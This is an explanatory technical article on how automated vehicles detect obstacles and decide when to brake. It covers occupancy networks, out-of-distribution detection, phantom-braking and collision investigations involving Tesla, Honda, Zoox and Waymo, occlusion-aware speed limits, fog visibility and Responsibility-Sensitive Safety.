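A camera has no returning beams to count, so camera-based systems use a trained network to estimate which space is occupied. *CGOcc* (2026) uses a typical set-up. The network receives images from six cameras and divides a volume 80 m long, 80 m wide and 6.4 m high into 0.4 m cubes called voxels. It marks each of the 640,000 voxels as free or as one of 17 classes.

Researchers score the result by intersection over union (IoU), which *Easy3D-Labels* (2025) defines as TP/(TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of voxels correctly marked full, FP is the number wrongly marked full, and FN is the number of full voxels the network missed. If a mattress fills 10 voxels and the network marks 8 of them plus 4 empty ones, the IoU is 8/(8 + 4 + 2), or 57 per cent.

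One common score averages the IoU over all the classes, and another merges the classes and measures only whether voxels are correctly marked as occupied. The merged score is more relevant to braking, since it still counts a mattress as detected if it is labelled as a car. The class average can also hide poor performance on unusual objects. *LetOccVote* (2026) explains that some methods leave the "others" class out of the average because its definition is unclear.

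Both scores heavily penalize small errors in distance. A network that places a thin barrier one voxel too far away scores zero for it, although an error of 0.4 m hardly changes when the vehicle must brake. Researchers introduced RayIoU, a variant that compares results along lines of sight, partly to correct this.

A more serious limitation for collision avoidance is that the grid ends 40 m from the vehicle, and stopping from 20 m/s on a dry road takes about 39 m. The unidentified object 60 m ahead in the earlier example would lie outside the grid. Networks of this kind also learn to recognise occupied space from labelled scenes. They can detect an object without identifying it correctly, but they could still miss one with a very unusual shape.

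Carmakers use such networks to address missed obstacles. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated a Tesla feature that moves a car through a car park while its user supervises by phone. Its closing report, *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, parked vehicles and short bollards. After a car failed to stop for a gate arm at a garage exit, Tesla installed a more detailed occupancy network in February 2025. In November it began using detections from a separate object-detection network as well. NHTSA gives no collision rates from before and after these updates, so their effect is unclear.

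### Recognising the unfamiliar

The classifier itself can also flag objects that fit none of its classes. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, or open-set recognition when the system must also label familiar objects correctly.

The simplest methods check how evenly the network's scores are spread across the classes. One measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.99, so the software flags the object as unfamiliar, while scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.10 and raise no flag. This method misses Nekrasov and colleagues' chair because the network confidently gave it the wrong label. An ensemble uses several trained networks and compares their outputs, which can catch an object that one network labels confidently but others label differently.

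*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) introduces LIDO, which uses the network's internal features instead. LIDO learns a typical feature vector for each known class and measures how closely each lidar point matches the nearest one. A second branch learns to give familiar points long feature vectors, so a short vector suggests something new. LIDO combines these measurements with entropy. The table compares it with earlier methods on the test recordings from *Spotting the Unexpected*.

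| Method | Familiar points wrongly flagged when 95% of unknown points are caught | Average precision (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | 81.5% | 0.95 |
| Extra class for unlabelled objects | 78.6% | 3.92 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 58.1% | 5.17 |
| LIDO | 34.3% | 14.99 |

The improvement is large, but 34 per cent of a 100,000-point scan is about 34,000 points, flagged to find a few dozen real ones. A vehicle would group these points into objects and ignore any objects outside its path, so the figure does not translate directly into a number of needless stops. Scores for whole objects are scarcer. In Nekrasov and colleagues' own tests, the best method found only 26 per cent of objects, counting an object as found if the predicted shape overlapped the real one by at least half.

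LIDO's advantage did not hold on nuScenes recordings with artificial objects inserted, where the ensemble had higher average precision, at 18.3 against 6.8 in scenes with one inserted object. However, the ensemble took 287 milliseconds even with its networks running in parallel, against 38 for LIDO. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels about 5 m in the extra time. LIDO also recognised familiar classes less accurately on those recordings than a standard network, scoring 60.6 against 72.8.

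Most earlier recordings came from clear days, which makes detection in bad weather harder to assess. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) provides 12,661 lidar scans that include night, rain and snow, with obstacles such as ladders, cardboard boxes and shopping carts. LIDO again did best at high detection rates, wrongly flagging 32.7 per cent of familiar points when it caught 95 per cent of the unknown ones. When the researchers fixed the threshold beforehand on separate recordings, as a real vehicle's designers must, the IoU for unknown objects was 1.07 per cent, meaning that roughly 90 points were wrongly flagged or missed for every one correctly flagged. Adding cameras did not reliably help, and in one of the two designs tested it made detection of unknown points worse under all five scoring methods.

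Both sets of results come from single scans. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) uses successive camera frames to make detection more accurate and consistent. Nekrasov and colleagues point out that camera methods also tend to score higher than lidar ones on this task, partly because researchers have worked on them for longer. Even so, the 2026 lidar scores do not support relying on an unfamiliarity detector alone for protection against debris.

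### How sure the vehicle must be

Every method above produces doubtful reports, so the designer must decide how much doubt still justifies braking. Let p be the probability that a reported hazard is real, C_false the cost of a needless stop, and C_miss the cost of a missed hazard. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The vehicle should therefore brake if

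p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

If failing to brake for a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. It should brake for an object that is 99.8 per cent likely to be harmless, since the remaining 0.2 per cent is above the threshold.

The formula assumes that braking prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold roughly doubles. The drawbacks of braking also depend on the situation. A needless stop wastes a few seconds on an empty street but could cause a crash with a lorry close behind. Slowing gently is less disruptive than an emergency stop, so it makes sense at a lower probability. The formula still weighs the harm of a collision against the drawbacks of braking, so a designer who wants a safety constraint would set the threshold from an acceptable collision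 rate instead.

Doubt about an object matters only if it could change the plan. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that simulates several plausible versions of the scene, such as one with an obstacle in a doubtful position and one without. It consults a slower, more capable model in the cloud only if the answer is likely to improve the plan. In driving simulations, this halved the number of unnecessary requests compared with consulting the model at fixed intervals. The vehicle kept control of its own braking throughout, which is sensible because emergencies allow so little time.

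A system that checks the road 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1 per cent of them wrongly report a hazard, the system raises 36 false alarms an hour, more than passengers would tolerate.

The usual remedy is to require a detection in several frames, as Akula and colleagues' golf cart did with its radar. If errors in successive frames were independent, three false reports in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, or about one false alarm in 28,000 hours. This adds a delay of at least 0.2 s between the first frame and the third, during which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 4 m. The delay is longer for objects that the detector finds only intermittently. If it detects a real object in 90 per cent of frames, independently, the chance of detecting it in all of any given three frames is only 73 per cent.

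In practice, errors in successive frames are correlated. A shadow that looks solid in one frame will probably look solid a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false frame has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 36 false frames an hour then form about 18 runs. A quarter of those runs last three frames or more, causing four or five false alarms an hour, over 100,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The log-odds update has the same weakness because it counts repeated measurements as fresh evidence.

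These figures also affect the value of p. Suppose a real unidentified hazard appears once in 100 hours of driving. If the system reacted to single frames, there would be about 1,800 false alarms for each real hazard, so p would be about 0.0006 and the rule would not justify braking. If it waited for three agreeing frames, there would be about 450 false alarms for each real hazard, so p would be about 0.002 and the rule would justify braking, including the needless stops. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that a threshold of 0.001 is useless without a good estimate of p. A network's score of 0.001 may not correspond to a 1 in 1,000 chance, and checking this would take many thousands of recorded cases.

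### Phantom braking

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a vehicle brakes for a hazard that isn't there. The table lists four NHTSA investigations of it, the first three into driver-assistance systems and the last into an automated driving system.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Crashes reported | Outcome or latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | closed June 2026, no action required |
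| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–2022 | nearly 3 million | 1,294 complaints | 47 | upgraded to an engineering analysis, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | engineering analysis opened January 2025 |
| Zoox robotaxis and test vehicles | 258 | 4 | 4 | closed March 2025 after a recall |

The Tesla and Honda reports are mostly owners' complaints, which the agency does not verify individually, so the rows are not directly comparable.

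In the Tesla case, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes typical speed losses of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often on sunny highways with shadows on the road. This means decelerations from a mild 1.5 m/s² to an emergency-level 8.9 m/s². Part of the pattern in Tesla's data coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A Washington Post analysis of complaints, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), found that about a third of the sudden slowdowns happened on two-lane roads, for example as an oncoming truck approached. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case because it found little danger to drivers, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

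Following distance helps explain how so many events could cause no crashes. If the driver behind copies the braking after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by that delay. For a drop of 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and a delay of 1.5 s, this is about 13 m. At 30 m/s, a two-second gap is 60 m and a half-second gap is 15 m. Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. With the same delay, a full stop from 20 m/s would shrink the gap by 30 m.

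The Honda complaints concern emergency braking, which is usually more violent. NHTSA recorded 31 alleged crashes and 50 alleged injuries in consumer complaints about the CR-V and Accord, while The Independent reported totals of 47 crashes and 112 injuries. Honda suggested that some customers did not fully understand the system's limits. It made the same argument in the later Insight and Passport case, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), which also records complaints that dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal.

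Zoox, a robotaxi company, had far fewer vehicles, but the evidence of harm was clearer. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by the company's automated driving system contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In its recall, Zoox acknowledged that the software may have wrongly predicted collisions and braked too hard. So C_false, the penalty for a false alarm in the braking rule, has to include injuries to people outside the vehicle.

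### Ignoring stationary radar echoes

Designers of older driver-assistance systems reduced phantom braking by discarding radar echoes from stationary objects. A car travelling at 20 m/s might close on the vehicle ahead at 2 m/s, but it closes at 20 m/s on everything fixed to the ground straight ahead, including bridges, overhead signs and manhole covers. A radar that cannot measure height reliably cannot distinguish a bridge above the road from an obstacle on it. Ignoring every echo that closes at the car's own speed prevents these false alarms, but it also causes the system to ignore a fire engine stopped in the car's path.

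This compromise suited adaptive cruise control, which mainly followed moving traffic while an attentive driver dealt with everything else. It became more dangerous as drivers began to rely on systems that also steered. In January 2018, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system was following another car on a highway in Culver City, California. When that car changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated into the space and, at about 31 mph, hit a fire truck parked in the lane. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and over-reliance on Autopilot, and to the system's design, which allowed him to disengage from driving.

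By February 2022 NHTSA was examining Autopilot's possible role in about a dozen crashes with vehicles at emergency scenes. Radar filtering plausibly contributed to some crashes of this kind, but it cannot explain them all. Tesla had begun removing radar from new cars in 2021, and flashing lights, darkness and inattentive drivers may also have contributed.

Later systems keep stationary echoes and use the camera to confirm them. This restores much of the missing protection, but if the camera software confirms only objects from its list of classes, an overturned trailer may fail the test, as the mattress did. The golf cart's edge test avoids that problem but produces many more false alarms.

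### Waymo's chains and gates

Automated driving systems with several types of sensor also hit stationary objects. NHTSA began investigating Waymo's robotaxis in May 2024. Its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. The next month, NHTSA wrote to Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

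A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), number 25E-034, covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had identified seven from between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo supplied nine more that happened between February and December 2024.

Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". It marked "not reported" in the form's separate field for the cause. The public therefore cannot tell how many of the barriers the software missed and how many it detected but misjudged. As the earlier calculation showed, an occupancy grid could easily miss a thin chain, but most gates are much larger, so it is more plausible that the software detected but misjudged them.

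The remedy was a software release that Waymo began installing on 7 November 2024 and had put on every vehicle by 26 December, months before it filed the recall. Waymo reports that the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gives no rate. The last listed collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo does not state in the filing which version that vehicle was running. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025), NHTSA closed its investigation after this recall and an earlier one, which Waymo had issued after a robotaxi hit a pole that the software had given too low a damage score.

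## Hidden obstacles and degraded sensors

NHTSA described several of the objects that Waymo's robotaxis hit as clearly visible, but a vehicle must also allow for things its sensors cannot detect. A van, a hedge or a hill can block a working sensor's view, and glare, fog, dust or darkness can impair a sensor even when nothing is in the way. Software can calculate where a van blocks the view and treat the space behind it as unknown. An impaired sensor is harder to plan around, because a camera dazzled by the sun may detect no objects, just as it would on an empty road.

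### Planning for people who may not be there

Planners handle a blocked view by adding hypothetical road users to the scene. The software repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Trace lines outward from the sensors until they meet something solid, which gives the area the vehicle can currently see.
2. Find where the edge of that area crosses a lane, a pavement or a gap between parked cars, and place a hypothetical vehicle or pedestrian there, just out of sight.
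3. Compute everywhere that road user could be at each later moment, given an assumed top speed. This is its reachable set, which the next section covers.
4. Choose a speed that leaves a safe response if the road user turns out to be real.

The software can rule out most of the hypothetical people as the vehicle moves forward and its sensors detect that the space is empty. It can also use earlier observations. If the space behind a van was empty half a second ago, a child running at 2.5 m/s can be no more than 1.25 m into it now.

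The last step uses the stopping-distance formula in reverse. If a hidden person could step into the vehicle's path d metres ahead, the highest speed from which it can still stop is

v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

For a visible gap of 10 m, a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 7 m/s², this gives √(2.1² + 140) − 2.1, or about 9.9 m/s (22 mph). On a slippery road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the limit falls to 7.8 m/s (17 mph). A driver who takes 1.5 s to react would have to slow to 5.3 m/s (12 mph) on the dry road, so a machine that reacts faster can safely pass the same van at a higher speed.

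The same reasoning applies to hidden vehicles at junctions. If a vehicle needs 4 s to pull out of a side road and clear the junction, and traffic on the main road travels at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the vehicle must be able to see 54 m along the main road. If a hedge limits the view to 40 m, the vehicle should creep forward until it can see the full 54 m.

### A child behind every parked car

The 10 m example assumes that the person appears while the vehicle is still 10 m away. On a street lined with parked cars, someone could step out when it is 3 m away, or almost alongside. The vehicle can avoid hitting them either by stopping in time or by passing before they have crossed the strip of road between the parked cars and its path. If that strip is s metres wide and the person moves at u m/s, they take s/u seconds to cross it, during which the vehicle travels v·s/u metres. One of the two escapes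 always works if the stopping distance is no longer than that:

v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ v·s/u, which simplifies to v ≤ 2b(s/u − t)

The table gives the resulting speed limits for the same reaction time and braking. These limits do not account for the person walking into the side of the passing vehicle.

| Space between parked cars and the vehicle's path | Person walking at 1.4 m/s | Child running at 2.5 m/s |
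|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 5.8 m/s (13 mph) | 1.4 m/s (3 mph) |
| 1.5 m | 10.8 m/s (24 mph) | 4.2 m/s (9 mph) |
| 2.0 m | 15.8 m/s (35 mph) | 7.0 m/s (16 mph) |

A planner that assumed a running child behind every parked car, with 1 m of clearance, would take nearly five minutes to drive down a 400 m street, compared with 36 seconds at 25 mph. Moving half a metre further from the parked cars triples the permitted speed in that case, so a vehicle should move over, if it has room, before it slows down.

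Designers make the assumption of hidden pedestrians workable by limiting or weighting it. They can assume that hidden pedestrians walk, or that they appear only from gaps wide enough for a person. They can also permit contact with a hidden person if it would be too slow to cause serious injury. Each limit explicitly excludes some cases from the safety guarantee. For example, a guarantee that assumes people walk does not cover a child who runs.

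Weighting means estimating how likely someone is to step out. Suppose a designer accepts one collision per million parked cars passed. If, on an ordinary afternoon, one parked car in 5 million hides someone who steps out too late for the vehicle to stop, the vehicle can keep its speed. If the rate outside a school at drop-off time is one in 20,000, the risk is 50 times the limit and the vehicle must slow down. These rates are invented, and real ones are difficult to measure because such collisions are rare. Still, a planner that applies the same rate everywhere will drive too slowly on most streets and too fast outside the school.

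### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into 24th Street. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The Waymo vehicle, travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need to be taken to hospital.

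NHTSA's opening notice describes the Suburban as double-parked, but the NTSB places it in the queue. The difference could affect a planner that accounts for people stepping out from behind parked cars but not from between cars waiting in traffic.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports a contact speed of under 6 mph. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Because impact energy increases with the square of speed, that collision would have carried more than five times as much energy. Waymo presents the difference as evidence of its system's safety benefit.

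Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that Waymo's model starts too late. It covers only what a driver does once the child is visible, and it assumes the driver has the same speed and position as the robotaxi. Koopman argues that a careful human driver would already have slowed down, because a child running out between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He makes the same criticism of Zoox, which called it unavoidable when its robotaxi hit an opening car door six days earlier. A careful driver might have slowed or moved over on seeing someone in the parked car.

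Waymo's own figures support Koopman's point about speed. Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, which here was at least 17² − 6² = 253, in miles per hour squared. A car starting 2 mph slower, at 15 mph, has only 15² = 225 to lose, so the same braking would have stopped it before contact. Neither agency made this estimate, which assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance from the car. The strict rule in the table would have limited the car to about 9 mph for a running child, if the queue stood 1.5 m from the vehicle's path.

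The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the vehicle had probably been speeding moments before, but the published figures don't show this. A car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph in about 6 m at an ordinary acceleration of about 1 m/s². The vehicle was also well below the limit where it hit her, and many human drivers would have been going faster. Waymo's comparison is useful evidence about braking, but it can't show whether the approach speed was reasonable.

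The federal investigation focuses mainly on the robotaxi's approach speed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the case, PE26001, on 28 January. The case covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and NHTSA is examining whether the robotaxi showed appropriate caution with a school, a crossing guard and other children nearby. NHTSA later asked how Waymo's vehicles detect school zones and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether its planner allowed for hidden pedestrians. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser quoted in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), has called on Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

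The NTSB's account, released on 3 March, did not determine the probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November, mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome. It mainly covers a separate query into whether a recall had stopped Waymo's vehicles from passing school buses whose red lights were flashing.

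### How a vehicle can measure its own visibility

The planner in Santa Monica could at least have calculated that it could not see behind the Suburban. In fog, the software must first work out how far it can see. Fog scatters light, so the contrast between an object and its background fades with distance:

C = C₀·e^(−σd)

In fog, an object's apparent contrast falls with distance as C = C₀e^(−σd), where C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance, and σ measures how thick the fog is. A vehicle can estimate σ from an object already on its map. If a road sign 50 m away shows 22 per cent of its clear-weather contrast, σ is about 0.03 per metre. A detector that needs at least 20 per cent of the normal contrast would then work only up to about 53 m.

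The software can check for glare and dirt by counting the pixels that are completely white, looking for blurred patches that stay in the same place from frame to frame, or checking whether lane markings disappear sooner than they should. A vehicle with several types of sensor can also compare their readings. If radar reports a car 80 m ahead and the camera shows nothing there, one of them is wrong. Designers can also train a network to recognise poor images, although it will have its own false alarms and missed detections.

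Once the vehicle has estimated how far it can see, it can treat the fog like the van and assume there is an obstacle at that distance. For a stationary obstacle 53 m away, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the earlier formula gives a maximum speed of about 24 m/s (54 mph). If glare hides only part of the image, the software can mark that part as unseen. An automated driving system that cannot continue safely at any useful speed should seek a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which it waits for help or better conditions. The stopping place matters because a car stopped in a foggy lane is a hazard to everyone behind it.

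A driver-assistance system that hands control back to the driver has to give its warning when visibility starts to fall, whether or not there is anything ahead, because the driver needs time to respond. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) and its driver needs 2.5 s to look up, understand the problem and brake, the car needs about 139 m to stop after the warning. If the system warns the driver only when a stationary car appears 53 m ahead, the collision happens after 1.8 s, before the driver has touched the brake.

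### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

US regulators have been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, warns drivers early enough. This driver-assistance system relies entirely on cameras to see the road. In October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes, in November 2023, killed a pedestrian.

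By March 2026 the count had risen to nine incidents, including the one death and one other injury. In its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

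In these crashes, the cameras missed the vehicle ahead, and the system that should have detected the cameras' poor view did not warn the driver in time. Either failure alone might have been survivable, because an alert driver can brake for a car that the software has missed.

Tesla deployed its system for detecting degraded cameras after it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. It started work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. It would apparently have made no difference in the other six.

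Nine incidents is a small number for a system that about 3.2 million vehicles have used, but calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far those vehicles drove in poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla maintains that its cameras can handle these conditions and that the driver remains responsible. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that "direct photon counting" eliminates the glare problem. The phrase appears to mean that the network reads the camera sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail that ordinary processing discards in very bright areas, but not detail lost because the sensor is fully saturated or because dust scatters light before it reaches the lens.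 In its March summary, NHTSA had no information on when Tesla deployed the feature or which vehicles had it.

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for details in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, changes that seem to make the warning easier to miss. It also asked for the thresholds at which the system recognises poor visibility, and for the time between recognising it and alerting the driver. The letter contrasts Tesla's website, which tells drivers to supervise the system actively, with a statement by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe that statement have less reason to watch the road in fog.

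NHTSA is also seeking all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, and the title alone doesn't show that Tesla's engineers thought removing radar was a mistake.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer a question about reducing false braking in poor visibility. The answers are not public. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

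A later crash has added to the pressure on Tesla. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

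### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

One argument for using only cameras is that signs, signals and lane markings are designed to be seen, and people drive without radar. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, and a large fleet with the same sensors gives a company a lot of consistent training data. With a single type of sensor, designers don't have to decide which type to trust when two give conflicting readings, as radar and cameras often did under bridges.

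Tesla's record on phantom braking offers some support for this view. Reports of phantom braking rose around the time the company dropped radar but later kept falling, with only three in 2026 by the time NHTSA closed its investigation, according to The Brake Report (2026). So relying on cameras did not permanently increase false alarms. But the decrease may have come with more missed detections, and NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had observed that trade-off in a question about false braking.

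A second type of sensor can help because different sensors fail in different conditions. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works better than a camera in darkness and low sun, but only radar works well in fog and dust. Suppose that in thick fog a camera misses a car ahead one time in 10, and radar misses it one time in 50. If the failures were independent, both would miss it one time in 500. The true rate would probably be higher, because some conditions impair both sensors, and the software that combines their data can reject a correct radar echo.

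Radar is most useful for the failure NHTSA describes, in which the system loses a vehicle ahead in glare, fog or dust. Stationary vehicles remain harder to detect, for the same reasons that older systems ignored their echoes, unless the radar can also measure height. Radar also provides a check on the camera, which a camera-only car lacks.

The physical case for adding radar is strong, at least for cars that people expect to use in fog and low sun. The crash evidence is weaker, because NHTSA has not found that radar would have prevented any of the nine incidents. The agency has asked Tesla for the distances at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Anyone with those figures could calculate the cars' maximum safe speed in each condition.

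## Worst-case safe distances

A speed limit for fog protects a vehicle against a stationary obstacle at the edge of its view. But cars, cyclists and pedestrians can move, and what they will do next is uncertain. A worst-case constraint requires the vehicle to stay safe whatever they do within assumed limits. It uses no probabilities, so it gives hard braking the same weight whether it happens daily or once in ten years.

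### The geometry of a collision

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving straight ahead at 1.5 m/s. A person 4 m ahead of it and 2 m to its right is walking left towards its path at 0.75 m/s. To check whether they will collide, the software subtracts the person's velocity from the robot's and treats the person as standing still. The relative velocity is 1.5 m/s forwards and 0.75 m/s to the right, which points straight at the person.

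The velocity obstacle is the set of all robot velocities that would lead to a collision if neither party changed speed or direction. Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller introduced it in the 1990s. The software adds the radius of the robot (say 0.5 m) to that of the person (0.3 m) and draws a circle of the combined radius, R, around the person. Any relative velocity that points into this circle leads to contact. From a distance d, the circle extends arcsin(R/d) to each side of its centre, or about 10° in this example. If the robot keeps its direction, it must either slow to below 1.0 m/s and let the person cross first, or speed up to more than 2.6 m/s and cross ahead of them.

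The calculation is quick, but it assumes that both parties hold their velocities, and its simplest version also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which a heavy vehicle can't do. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the vehicle's braking distance is the 28.6 m calculated earlier, so it can't stop before hitting a wall 20 m away. Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama named this an inevitable collision state in the early 2000s, meaning that every available action ends in contact.

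Steering can sometimes prevent a collision when braking cannot. If the obstacle is a stalled car and the next lane is free, moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s, during which the vehicle travels 18 m and just clears it. Checking every combination of steering and braking would take too long, so software can test a few, such as full braking and a swerve to each side. The state is safe if any of these avoids a collision. Otherwise, the software treats a collision as inevitable, which is sometimes wrong, but only on the side of caution. The test also depends on where other road users will go, so the designer needs to assume limits on their behaviour.

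### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of such limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and automated driving technology. They start with one car following another. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes only gently. The rear car needs a gap of at least

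d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least it will brake afterwards
- b_max, the hardest the front car will brake

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 m while responding, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The gap must therefore be 65.4 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

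The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35.0 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Both cars travel at 30 m/s | 79.1 m |

The safe gap depends most on how hard the rear car can brake. Guaranteeing 6 m/s² instead of 4 nearly halves the gap, whereas allowing for a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² adds only 5 m. For cars driving towards each other, the safe gap is the sum of both stopping distances, about 131 m with the same values for each car, although RSS lets the designer assume harder braking from the car on the wrong side of the road.

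The sideways rule follows the same pattern. Each car may drift towards the other with a limited sideways acceleration during the response time, and must then brake sideways until it stops drifting. The remaining gap must be at least a small margin, μ, because no car holds a perfectly straight line. With a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s², sideways braking of 1 m/s² and μ = 0.1 m, two cars driving straight need 0.29 m between them. If one is already drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 0.79 m.

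Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, which RSS calls a dangerous situation. Each car's required action, its "proper response", depends on which of the two safe distances was lost last. If one car was following another and came too close, the rear car may accelerate up to the acceleration limit during the response time, then must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again. If the cars were side by side and one drifted over, the proper response is to stop the drift. The car being cut off doesn't have to brake under this basic rule.

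Under RSS, a car that fails to make its proper response is responsible for the resulting crash. When someone else responds improperly, a car must still avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another.

### What the proof covers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the car in front. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the formula guarantees just enough room for the proper response, which ends with the car either at a safe distance again or stopped. The same argument then applies from that point. If every road user follows the rules, no collisions occur.

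The rules also apply to each pair of road users separately. A car works out its proper response to each neighbour and follows the strictest. The designers chose the definitions so that these responses never conflict. A rule requiring a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind could create a conflict, since the car in front might be braking.

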